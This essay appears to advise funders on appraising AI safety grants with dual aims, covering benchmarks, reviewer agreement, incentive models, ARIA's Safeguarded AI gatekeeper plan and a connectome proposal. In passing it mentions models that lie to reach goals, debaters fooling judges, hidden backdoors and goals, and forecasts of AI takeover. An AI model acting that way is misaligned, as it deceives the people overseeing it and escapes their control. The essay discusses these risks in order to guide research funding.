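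That is a good argument if scaling fixes the problem in time and well enough. A correlation can't establish either, because it describes only how the models rank against each other. The most truthful of 26 models may still be far too unreliable to run a power station. A high correlation may also mean that the benchmark misses the dangerous part of the problem. TruthfulQA tests models on common misconceptions, and a model that can answer those questions correctly might still lie when lying would help it achieve a goal.

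The correlations are also better evidence against a company's claim about its new model than against a research method. A team can test a method by comparing the same model with and without it, which removes capability differences between models. The 2024 study acknowledges that even the Brier score can be useful for this, but it replies that norms restricting benchmarks to such comparisons have been weak in the past, because researchers ignore them once a benchmark becomes popular. A funder can enforce the restriction by refusing to count any result that compares different models. It can also ask for a general benchmark to be run alongside the safety one, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend for capabilities externalities.

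The distinction matters most for research on supervising stronger AI, which the study harshly criticises as repackaged capability work. Its evidence is that better models score higher on QuALITY and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But debate researchers can use the same questions to measure something else, such as how often a weaker judge reaches the right answer after hearing both sides. A capable debater might make the judge more accurate or fool it, and researchers couldn't tell which from the debater's own test score.

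### How well reviewers judge proposals

Many proposals have no suitable benchmark. The 2024 study left out interpretability, the detection of hidden backdoors and some other areas because they lacked well-established benchmarks. In those areas a funder has to rely on people's judgement, and reviewers agree with each other less than one might hope.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, wanted to test whether AI models can judge safety proposals, and first had to measure how much human judges agree with each other. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals answering 45 research questions, then recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

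Before discussing two proposals for the same question, researchers agreed on which one they preferred 53% of the time, about the same as chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% overall afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when researchers had discussed the proposals and said they were strongly confident.

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one such confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain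 by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

The comparison somewhat favours the humans. The researchers gave their preferences after talking to a colleague, whereas each model judged alone. The 77% figure also covers only pairs that one researcher found easy to separate, and a real funder has to decide the close cases too. On the other hand, the researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, and a careful reviewer with a week might do much better.

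More importantly, the labels are opinions. Nobody carried out the 135 projects to see which ones made AI safer, so two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The proposals were also all written as safety research, so the test measures whether a reviewer can pick the better of two safety proposals, which is a different skill from noticing that a proposal isn't really about safety.

One of the models' weaknesses would help applicants who present ordinary AI research as safety research. When the models compared two proposals that answered the same research question, their explanations suggested that in 42% of cases they had decided mainly on how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. A foundation that used AI to screen applications might therefore favour applicants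 who repeat the wording of its call for proposals, which is easy to do with any project. It would do better to have two people score each application separately, discuss it, and record how confident they are.

### Questions for an applicant

Reviewers can get more out of an application by asking about things that a persuasive introduction doesn't cover.

**Would you do this work if safety were not mentioned?** A yes suggests that the project has other attractions and might happen without the grant. The project may still be useful for safety, because people can do valuable safety work for other reasons. Suppose 30% of applications are ordinary AI research relabelled as safety research, and 80% of those applicants would answer yes, compared with 40% of the rest. A yes then raises the chance that an application is relabelled from 30% to 46%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not a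 rejection.

The funder should ask what the applicant would change about the project if safety didn't matter, rather than whether they would still do it, because anyone can say no. Someone with a real safety aim can usually name an experiment they would drop or a different model they would study. The funder can also ask to see earlier proposals for the same work. If only the introduction has changed, the safety case was probably added later. It could still be correct, for example if the applicant is a neuroscientist who has only recently started to worry about AI.

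**What result would show that the safety idea is wrong?** A good answer names a test that the project could fail. For example, a team developing a detector for harmful requests might say its idea has failed if a linear probe does as well as the detector on disguised requests. "Our next model will score higher on TruthfulQA" is a bad answer, because a larger model would probably score higher without the team's method.

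A clear answer shows that the applicant has thought about how the method is supposed to work, but not that it is likely to work or that it would reduce the risk from advanced AI if it did. A vague answer is more worrying in engineering than in theory, where researchers may spend years working out the right test. A theorist should still be able to say what would make them give up.

A funder can ask applicants who else would pay for the work. If the applicant names an AI company, the work might happen without the grant, and the funder has a reason to check for a capability gain. Companies also pay for safety research they believe in, so a company's interest doesn't make the work unsafe or fake. But the applicant should explain what the foundation's money would add, such as publishing the results or testing a competitor's models.

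The answer "nobody" is harder to interpret, because the work may be a neglected public good or a bad idea. The applicant can say who has turned the project down and why, and the funder can call one of them to check.

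## Keeping a grant with two aims focused on safety

An applicant can answer all these questions honestly and still do little for safety. Suppose a team wins $1 million for a brain map that should help both AI safety and epilepsy research. A year later, two hospitals want the data and a medical journal has accepted a paper, but the safety analysis hasn't produced any results. The team could easily spend its second year mostly on epilepsy without anyone deciding to give up on safety. The chance of a safety payoff, *p*, would then be lower than the funder estimated when it approved the grant.

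### Effort follows what is easy to measure

The standard economic account of this problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They argue that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives, because most jobs involve several tasks and a reward for one can draw effort away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may stop teaching whatever the test leaves out.

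Here is a small version of the model with invented numbers. The brain-mapping team chooses how many months to spend on safety work, *s*, and on medical work, *m*. It picks the combination that gives the highest value of

6*s* + (6 + *α*)*m* − ½*s*² − ½*m*² − ½*sm*

The team finds both kinds of work interesting, so each starts with a value of 6 per month. Medical work also brings a reward, *α*, such as a publication or a better chance of renewal. The squared terms make each further month less attractive than the last. The final term makes each kind of work more of a burden the more the team does of the other. The best choice satisfies *s* + ½*m* = 6 and *m* + ½*s* = 6 + *α*.

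| Extra reward for medical work (*α*) | Months on safety | Months on medicine | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The team works harder as the reward rises, so a funder who looked at total activity would think the grant was going well. Meanwhile, the safety work shrinks and eventually stops, although the team finds it as interesting as ever.

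If a month of safety work is worth *B*ₛ to the funder and a month of medical work is worth *B*ₘ, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward becomes

*α* = (*B*ₘ − ½*B*ₛ) / (1 + ¾*rσ*²)

where *r* is how much the team dislikes risk and *σ*² is how much luck affects the measured result. Suppose luck plays no part and a month of medical work is worth 3. If a month of safety work is worth 4, the funder should offer a reward of 1 for medical work. If safety work is worth 6, the best reward is zero, and above that the funder should discourage medical work, perhaps by capping the time spent on it.

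A safety funder can't reduce *α* to zero just by leaving medical results out of the contract, because journals, hospitals and universities reward them anyway. Paying customers create a similar incentive for start-ups such as the interpretability company Goodfire.

The result reverses when the two kinds of work help each other. Suppose each month of medical work makes safety work easier, for example because both need the same clean recordings. The last term then becomes +½*sm*, and the starting value is lowered from 6 to 2 so that the team still begins with four months of each. A medical reward of 3 now raises safety work from 4 months to 6. If a proponent says the aims support each other, the funder can check this by asking which medical tasks the safety analysis needs.

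### Doubts about means that serve two goals

A second aim may also change what people believe about a project. *The dilution model* (Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski, 2007) reports six studies of what happens when people think of one activity as serving several goals. In one, people who read that eating tomatoes helps prevent both cancer and an eye disease thought tomatoes were less effective against cancer than people who read only about the cancer benefit did. The paper's explanation is that each additional goal weakens the mental link between the activity and the first goal.

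The effect also showed up in people's choices. After using a pen that doubled as a laser pointer, people were less likely to pick it when they only needed to write. The laser didn't make the pen write any worse, so it changed how people saw the pen.

These studies are therefore poor evidence that a second aim makes research less effective. They suggest that a reviewer who reads about a brain map's medical uses might instinctively underrate its chance of helping with safety. If a funder then deliberately discounts the project because of Lewis's warning about suspicious convergence, the project may be penalised twice. One remedy is to have some reviewers estimate *p* from a version of the proposal that leaves out the side benefits. However, the studies concerned everyday products and habits, and expert reviewers may behave differently.

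If the researchers themselves started to doubt that their work helped with safety, they could put less effort into it. The experiments didn't test that. A funder who suspects it should look at staff time and completed safety analyses, because a survey of the team's confidence could show a drop even if the work hadn't changed.

Having two goals also limits which projects people consider. *The multifinality constraints effect* (Köpetz, Faber and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments on people who had several goals at once. People can avoid a conflict between goals by looking for an option that serves all of them, but fewer options do. A foundation that asks every safety applicant for a medical or commercial use will lose most purely theoretical projects before it compares any proposals.

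### Evidence from climate policy

Governments often justify cutting greenhouse gas emissions by pointing to other benefits, which researchers call co-benefits. It is easier to study whether co-benefits win support than to study anything in AI safety, and the findings are mixed.

*Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (Bain, Milfont and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 6,196 people in 24 countries. People who expected climate action to bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to act. These beliefs predicted willingness to act about as strongly as believing climate change was important, including among people who doubted it was real. But this is a correlation, and people who already favor climate action may be readier to believe it has other benefits.

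Experiments on whether co-benefits raise public support for climate policy have had mixed results. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Bernauer and McGrath found that arguments based on co-benefits did no better among Americans than the usual argument about climate risk. In *Renewable energy policy design and framing influence public support in the United States* (2017), Stokes and Warshaw found that support for requiring utilities to use more renewable energy rose when people read that it would create jobs or reduce air pollution. Adding actual benefits to a policy may also help. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US* (2020), Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes found more support for climate plans that included measures such as affordable housing or a job guarantee.

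So co-benefits can probably win some support, particularly when they are concrete, but a funder shouldn't assume that mentioning them is enough. All these studies measured what people said in surveys, and none shows that a government cut emissions further as a result.

There is better evidence that a second aim can change which measures look attractive. China planned to turn coal into synthetic natural gas, partly to clean up the air in its cities. *Air quality, health, and climate implications of China's synthetic natural gas development* (Qin, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) estimated that using all of the gas in homes would prevent about 32,000 early deaths a year from outdoor air pollution. Doing so would also increase carbon dioxide emissions, because making the gas takes so much energy. The climate benefit of the American switch from coal to ordinary gas was merely uncertain, but a government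 that chose synthetic gas for its effect on air quality would make climate change worse.

Counting both benefits can also justify doing more for the climate. In *The impact of human health co-benefits on evaluations of global climate policy*, Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2019) added the health effects of air pollution to an economic model of climate policy, and accounted for the cooling effect of some air pollution. In this model, emissions cuts brought net benefits immediately, and the best policy could limit warming to 2°C or less, depending on the value placed on health. The model still included the damage from warming, so a measure couldn't score well by helping health while neglecting the climate.

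The closest match to the multitask model is the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries meet part of their climate targets by paying for emissions cuts in poorer ones. Projects were also supposed to help the host country develop sustainably, but they earned credits only for the emissions cuts. Sutter and Parreño (2007), in *Does the current Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) deliver its sustainable development claim?*, assessed the first 16 registered projects. About 72% of the expected credits were likely to represent real cuts, but less than 1% came from projects likely to do much for sustainable development, and no project was likely to do well on both.

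People neglected the side benefit in that case because emissions were what they could count and sell. In a grant for AI safety and medicine, the medical results will usually be easier to count, so safety is the aim more likely to be neglected.

### Christiano on near-term applications

A visible second use can also affect what outsiders think an agenda is for. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. Companies were using alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive. Christiano worried that if people came to see such chatbots as alignment's main success, those who found them annoying would turn against alignment research as a whole. Hardly anyone wants AI to kill everyone, but people disagree about what a chatbot should refuse to say, so the research could lose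 supporters over a dispute that has little to do with its main purpose.

Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, did not dispute this claim, but he objected to treating work on existential safety as separate from near-term uses. Christiano agreed with most of the reply. He thought some near-term applications might even be top priorities for people who want to do good. He also said it was worthwhile to help the people who use alignment techniques, both to learn from their difficulties and to make friends. But he wanted to be clear about his own aim, because clear goals make for better research and because he might otherwise mislead people about his priorities.

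Near-term uses can supply staff as well as feedback. A company that needs reliable products will train engineers to test and correct models, and some of those engineers may later work on more dangerous systems. How much their training helps depends on how similar the problems are. Learning to detect when a model is deceiving its users is more relevant to advanced AI than learning to stop a chatbot swearing.

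A funder can accept both arguments by paying a team to work with hospitals or companies, provided the grant agreement states what the team should learn about safety from them. Christiano's own call for proposals, *AI alignment topics*, offered money for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general, and that addresses the danger of AI permanently sending society off course rather than short-term problems.

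### How Safeguarded AI changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which has had both safety and economic aims from the start. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that would let people use powerful AI without having to trust it. People and AI systems would first write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and a precise safety requirement. The plan's example of a requirement is a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing. A powerful AI would then design a controller for the grid and look for a proof that the controller meets the requirement. A much simpler program would check the proof, and the controller would run the grid only if the proof passed.

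Economic value was part of the safety argument. Dalrymple hoped that countries would agree to use the most powerful AI only through gatekeepers, and a safe but useless demonstration wouldn't have persuaded them. In his model, countries could rationally agree if making superhuman AI safe to release took less than 15 years and gatekeepers gave them more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime.

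The programme has since changed a great deal. In 2025 ARIA opened an £18 million competition for non-profits to develop the machine learning for gatekeepers, then cancelled it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI was improving faster than he had expected, and that many of the capabilities would therefore soon arrive without the grant. He had already thought ARIA would probably choose nobody. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's 2026 programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the idea that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available.

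In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann concludes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The new plan aims to make society more resilient instead.

| | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main route to safety | Agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Critical systems that can withstand attacks and errors |
| Machine learning | A major project at one institution | Cancelled, with the £18 million moved to software tools |
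| First applications | Areas such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Cybersecurity |
| Economic value sought from an application | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year |

These documents show a large change in how the programme is meant to make AI safer, but they don't show that economic aims displaced safety. The economic target for each application stayed the same, and the funding round that ARIA dropped was for industrial uses. Resilience wasn't a new aim, since the 2024 plan already included defending society against rogue AI. Secure software is a narrower goal than controlling every use of powerful AI, but it still has a stated connection to the danger.

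Two details deserve some suspicion. One of Dalrymple's reasons for the new applications was that results come faster in information technology, an attraction the multitask model would predict. He also expects AI companies to use the programme's open-source tools to train models that are better at formal reasoning, which may help researchers verify software but is also a capability gain. ARIA wrote all these documents itself, and a funder is unlikely to describe its own change of plan as drift. Still, its reasons are specific and mostly concern events outside the programme.

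### Grant terms and their costs

A funder can make drift easier to notice by giving each aim its own budget and milestones. If the safety analysis has $200,000 and a named researcher, the team can't move the money to epilepsy without asking. Holmstrom and Milgrom would also divide the work between people, so that whoever does the hard-to-measure task isn't tempted to neglect it for an easy-to-measure one. Separating the aims adds administration and reduces flexibility. The two groups may also stop sharing what they learn, which was a main reason for combining the aims. They can still share expensive equipment if the grant agreement specifies who has priority when both need it.

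Milestones have to measure something the grant could change. In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), its April call for proposals, ARIA asked applicants to propose a measure for each technical objective and test existing tools on it first. Applicants also had to predict how their own work and general progress in AI would each change the scores. This guards well against taking credit for what would have happened anyway, though it takes time and the predictions may be little better than guesses. A team may also choose a safety milestone because it's easy to reach.

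**Making renewal depend on a safety result** gives safety some of the reward that the medical work gets from journals and hospitals. The result should be one that the team could report honestly either way, such as whether brain data helps to detect hidden goals better than a simple probe does. If only good news leads to renewal, the team has a reason to choose weak tests or describe a failure as promising. A funder can avoid this by inviting a team that cleanly disproves its own idea to propose another, but it will then sometimes pay for a second failure.

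Short deadlines may also discourage ambitious research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, which had shorter review cycles and tolerated failure less. The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. They also had more freedom to change direction, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the deadlines.

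A stopping rule saves money only if the test behind it is good enough. Suppose a foundation funds 100 brain-mapping projects like the one in the earlier example, with a 2% chance of a safety payoff worth 1,000 points and expected side benefits of 6 points each. It pays $400,000 for the first year and the other $600,000 only if the project passes a safety test. The test passes 90% of the projects that would eventually succeed and 30% of those that would fail, so about 31 continue. The foundation spends $58.7 million instead of $100 million and keeps 1.8 of the 2 expected successes. If the projects it stops leave no side benefits, the figures per $1 million are:

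| Rule | Safety payoff | Side benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund every project to the end | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Stop after a test that passes 90% of eventual successes | 31 | 3 | 34 |
| Stop after a test that passes 50% of eventual successes | 17 | 3 | 20 |

With the better test, the brain map scores higher than the competing pure theory project, which has 30 points. The foundation would do better without a stopping rule if it had to use the worse test. This assumes that the foundation can spend the savings on equally good projects. Stopping also halves the side benefits per dollar, so the rule will be unpopular with anyone who supported the grant for medical reasons. The foundation could invite them to pay for the remaining work.

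ARIA's cancelled competition is an example of a funder stopping before spending most of the money. ARIA had budgeted £1 million for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids, and had said from the start that it might choose nobody. The £18 million was therefore still available when the case for spending it weakened. But the June call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required full applications of 30–50 pages and promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Applicants bore much of the burden of keeping ARIA's options open, and good teams may be less willing to apply next time.

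**Publication conditions.** The funder may want two conditions on publication. One is a promise to publish the safety result even if it's negative, so that the team can't report a medical success and leave out a failed safety idea. This takes little beyond the researchers' time, although a company may resist because bad results put off customers. The other is a review before the team releases anything that could speed up AI or help someone misuse it. For the £18 million grant, ARIA wanted tight security and a board that would decide on releases in the public interest, and it ruled out for-profit companies and universities as direct hosts. Such conditions delay publication and exclude some capable teams. They also reduce side benefits, because other researchers can't use data or software that stays secret.

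Outside testing makes all these terms harder to evade. In the cybersecurity projects, teams work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA's current funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, says a separate partner will attack each system they build. The 2026 call offered each team £2.5–3.5 million and required the attackers to test every team's system in every cycle, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. This arrangement is expensive and suits software better than theory, where eight weeks may be too short to produce anything worth attacking. For a $1 million brain map, the funder could pay one independent researcher to repeat the main safety analysis before deciding whether to renew the grant.

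## Worked appraisal: neuroscience research for AI safety

The brain map in the earlier examples was hypothetical, but neuroscientists have proposed real ones. The broadest case for them is the NeuroAI roadmap by Mineault and colleagues. They point out that people handle unfamiliar situations well, usually explore without hurting themselves, and cooperate. Researchers who understood how brains do this might be able to give AI systems the same abilities. Because a faithful copy of a human brain could also be violent and biased, the team would rather copy only particular properties.

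### What the roadmap proposes

One proposal for making AI harder to fool is to build *sensory digital twins*, neural networks that learn to predict how an animal's neurons respond to what it sees or hears. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay by one of the roadmap's authors, describes a model that recognises a photo of a chihuahua but confidently labels it a microwave once someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. If a digital twin showed why such noise doesn't fool brains, developers could try to build the same resistance into AI.

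Mineault and colleagues tested part of this idea in simulation, using a small network trained to resist attacks as a stand-in for the brain. A second network then learned from either the first one's answers alone or its answers and internal activity. With little training data, the second network got 45% of attacked inputs right when it copied only the answers and 62% when it also copied the activity. But ordinary adversarial training reached 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point, which developers could also get by roughly doubling the computing power. In another test, the benefit disappeared when the copied activity was noisy, as real brain recordings are. The team concludes that brain data offers only a narrow direct route to more robust AI, though it may still inspire better methods.

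A second proposal is to simulate a whole brain. Researchers could base the simulation on recordings and behaviour, or build it neuron by neuron from a *connectome*, a map of a brain's neurons and their connections. A simulated person might share human values, and other people could reason about it much as they reason about each other. But it might also inherit human aggression, or think too fast for anyone to follow. A workshop on neuroscience and AI safety rated brain emulation as potentially the most useful approach and the least feasible. Mapping a single human connectome with electron microscopes would cost an estimated $20–59 trillion.

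Developers could also train AI on brain data directly. People's brain activity might reveal how they reach a moral judgement, which their final answer doesn't. So far there is little evidence that this helps. Speech models trained on brain scans of people listening to stories got better at several language tasks, but a study that trained language models on scans of people making moral decisions found no benefit, perhaps because it had too little data. Asking people also gets information faster. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, whereas the best systems in the roadmap's survey decode about 13 from electrodes implanted in the brain and 7 from fMRI scans.

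The proposal most relevant to the connectome project is to infer the brain's *reward functions*, the internal signals that make some outcomes feel better than others. Mammals have many drives, and most weaken once satisfied. An AI with such drives, asked to make a few paper clips, would have little reason to turn the whole world into them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that all human goals come ultimately from fairly simple, genetically specified circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wants researchers to reverse-engineer the circuits behind social and moral instincts, edit them, and install the results in AI.

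Many different reward functions can explain the same data, so it's hard to tell which one a brain is using. In related work on vision, researchers score AI models on how well they match recordings from the visual system. These scores have been flat for six years on nine datasets, so they give little guidance about the brain's goals.

### The connectome proposal

Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who helped write the roadmap, have turned the idea about reward circuits into a budget request. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, they ask Congress for $30 million a year for five years. The National Science Foundation would pass the money to a new nonprofit, which would map five small-mammal brains and publish the results openly.

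The five brains come from four species, although the essay describes them as five. Two are from mice, one male and one female. The others are from a prairie vole, which forms monogamous bonds; a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and closer to primates; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies. Researchers hope to compare them to find the circuits that make some animals more social than others. With only one animal of each kind, though, they couldn't easily tell differences between species from differences between individuals.

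The schedule is ambitious. The organisation would install microscopes and release a pilot map of ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain, in its first year. It would finish mapping the male mouse brain by the end of year two, label the reward circuits in year three, and add the three other species in year four. It would spend about $50 million on equipment and $100 million on running costs.

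The price depends on a new method. Older projects cut brains into thin slices, photographed them with electron microscopes, and paid people to correct the computer's tracing of each neuron. For a whole mouse brain, Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate of 300,000 to 1 million person-years for the corrections alone. The new method gives neurons different combinations of proteins, which act as barcodes that help a computer tell the neurons apart under a light microscope. If this removes the need for human correction, each further mouse brain might cost about $7 million after an initial outlay of $10 million. The proposal's average of $30 million a brain leaves plenty of room for overruns, but it would not be enough if the barcodes failed.

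Payne runs E11 Bio, which is developing this technology, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which set up E11 Bio. They probably know as much as anyone about whether the plan is feasible, but they also have an obvious stake in it.

Even a perfect map would leave much of the safety work undone. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly, how the connections change with learning, or how chemicals such as hormones alter them. Researchers published the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986, and they are still proposing large experiments to work out how its nervous system produces behaviour. Results from fruit flies are more encouraging. A simple simulation based on the fly connectome reproduced known feeding and grooming behaviour, and researchers have begun to trace some of the fly's separate drives. But feeding is much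 easier to explain than a vole's attachment to its mate.

### Other money for the same work

NIH already supports similar research through its BRAIN CONNECTS programme, whose first 11 grants should total $150 million over five years, the same amount Marblestone and Payne request. Five of the grants fund electron-microscope methods of mapping the mouse brain, and three fund methods that use genetic barcodes. Wellcome, a large British medical foundation, published its own plan for a mouse connectome in 2023. The NIH grants develop technology and don't guarantee five finished brains, but someone else will probably map a mouse brain eventually. A safety funder's money would probably make more difference if spent on the vole, tree shrew and mole-rat, which are also the animals the safety argument depends on.

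Safety money for neuroscience is much scarcer. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* offers most projects between $10,000 and a little over $300,000, from a total of $4.5–5.5 million a year. At $5 million a year, Foresight would need 30 years to pay for the connectome project. It has funded a cheaper way to map brains with light microscopes and several early attempts at brain simulation. But Foresight prefers simple working models to "costly long-term research", and by October 2025 it had announced that it was changing the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects that round.

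### The medical estimate

Marblestone and Payne describe autism, schizophrenia, depression and binge eating as partly disorders of the brain's wiring, which a wiring diagram of a healthy brain could help researchers understand. The potential benefit is large. In 2019, people lost about 530 million years of healthy life to neurological and psychiatric disorders, counting both early deaths and years lived with illness. That was 21% of the global burden of disease.

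But a connectome doesn't treat anyone. To value one dataset, a funder has to estimate how much of the burden better treatments could remove, how much of that improvement needs a whole-brain map, and how much sooner this project would provide one. The percentages here are guesses, and the gains are totals for the whole $150 million project:

| Assumption | Supporter | Middle | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
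| Share of the yearly burden that treatments aimed at brain circuits could remove | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Share of that benefit that needs a whole-brain map | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| How much sooner the benefit arrives because of the project | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Chance that the project succeeds and its findings hold up in people | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that advanced AI doesn't find the treatments first | 60% | 30% | 20% |
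| Healthy life-years gained | 572,000 | 32,000 | 1,060 |
| Cost per healthy life-year | $260 | $4,700 | $140,000 |

The middle estimate is 0.006% of one year's burden. The supporter's estimate is 540 times the sceptic's, though they differ by at most a factor of five on any one assumption. A funder learns very little from the 530 million figure until it has chosen values for the other rows.

The third row already allows for NIH and Wellcome. The last row matters because brain treatments take a long time to develop. Chemists made Prozac in 1972, and American regulators approved it in 1987. Surgeons implanted prototype deep brain stimulators in the late 1960s, but the devices were not approved until 1997. A treatment based on a map from 2030 might not reach patients until the 2040s or later.

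Ordinary medical research provides a rough check on the middle column. At the average rate that Azoulay and colleagues found for NIH grants, $150 million leads to about a tenth of an approved drug. Suppose a good drug gives 20,000 people an extra year of healthy life each year for 15 years, or 300,000 years in all. A tenth of that is 30,000, and a 30% chance that AI doesn't make the same advance first reduces it to 9,000. The middle column's estimate for a set of animal brain maps is therefore more than three times what the same money would produce through average NIH grants. That could be true of an unusually useful dataset, but a cautious funder might use 9,000 instead.

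### The deadline

The safety benefit has to arrive while people can still use it. Mineault and colleagues report that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. They put the doubling time for AI computing power at 6 to 10 months. Over five years, the gap becomes enormous:

| | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
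|---|---|---|
| Electrode recording | 5.2 years | 1.9 times |
| Electrode recording with the investment the team recommends | 2 years | 5.7 times |
| Imaging | 1.6 years | 8.7 times |
| AI computing power, slower estimate | 10 months | 64 times |
| AI computing power, faster estimate | 6 months | 1,024 times |

Neuroscience can be useful without growing as fast as AI, because a dataset only has to be big enough for its purpose, and some nearly are. The team estimates that a good digital twin of neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex needs about three hours of recording, which researchers can collect in one session, and that a twin of neurons in a later visual area needs about 26 hours. But the team doesn't expect anyone to record every neuron in a brain in time to matter for AI safety.

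Forecasts of AI progress suggest there may be little time. The AI Futures Project estimates when companies will have a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. If Congress funded the connectome project at the start of 2027 and everything went to plan, the male mouse map would be ready at the end of 2028 and the maps of the other species at the end of 2030. If the 2027 forecast is right, the first map would come one to two years after AI had overtaken the best human researchers, and the more informative ones at least three years after.

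However, the deadline keeps moving. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group's dates had hardly changed by August. November's much shorter forecast followed new estimates of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to these estimates. Paul Christiano thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and many others remained sceptical.

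A funder should therefore plan for a range of dates. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the important decisions about advanced AI will come after the project is due to finish, and a 50% chance that the project finishes on schedule, the chance of having useful maps in time is 10%.

Supporters have two decent replies. The first is that the November forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and Christiano is calling for a pause. If governments agreed to a pause of several years, slow research would become much more valuable, and it would need to have started beforehand. The second is that AI will speed up neuroscience too, though it would help more with analysis than with preparing tissue. Even if a brain map came late, superhuman AI researchers could use it to help make their successors safer, provided people could trust them to do so.

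### Possible capability gains

The roadmap's evaluations mostly concern whether each approach would work, so a funder has to look for capability gains in the details:

| Approach | Intended safety benefit | Reason to expect a capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory digital twins | AI that is harder to fool | In simulation, copying a robust network also improved accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Brain simulation | Human-like values | A full simulation would itself be a route to human-level AI |
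| Training on brain data | Judgement closer to people's | Speech models got better at language tasks |
| Designs based on human cognition | Separate parts that people can inspect | The stated aim is AI that is "qualitatively safer and more capable" |
| Training that follows the order of evolution | Mistakes that people can predict | Agents might need less data and act more independently |
| Inferring reward functions | Safer goals | Better goals could also help an agent explore and learn |

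Inferring reward functions looks like the safest choice, because it mainly changes an AI system's goals. Training on brain data is more worrying. Mineault and colleagues compare it to process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as correct answers and has already made language models better at mathematics. If brain data worked as well as they hope, AI companies would probably want to use it to improve their models too.

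One selling point of the connectome proposal in IFP's essay is that brain wiring could guide the design of chips that use less energy, at a time when data centres are struggling to find enough power. Such chips would make computing cheaper, which would let companies train and run more AI. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should count this against the proposal, although the chips would take years to design and manufacture.

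The deadline limits this harm as well as the benefit. If the maps come too late to make AI safer, they'll probably also come too late to speed up its development much. A supporter who expects the maps in time to influence how companies train AI can't assume they'll affect only safety.

### The appraisal

The medical and safety estimates need a common unit. Suppose the safety payoff is a cut of one-tenth of a percentage point in the chance that AI causes human extinction. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, with an average of 40 years left each, that payoff is worth 320 million life-years. The chance of achieving it depends on four steps, for which these figures are again guesses:

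| Input | Supporter | Middle | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maps are ready in time | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| Researchers work out what the social circuits compute | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| The result makes AI safer than other methods would | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| AI companies adopt it | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of a safety payoff (*p*) | 0.8% | 0.0075% | 0.00002% |
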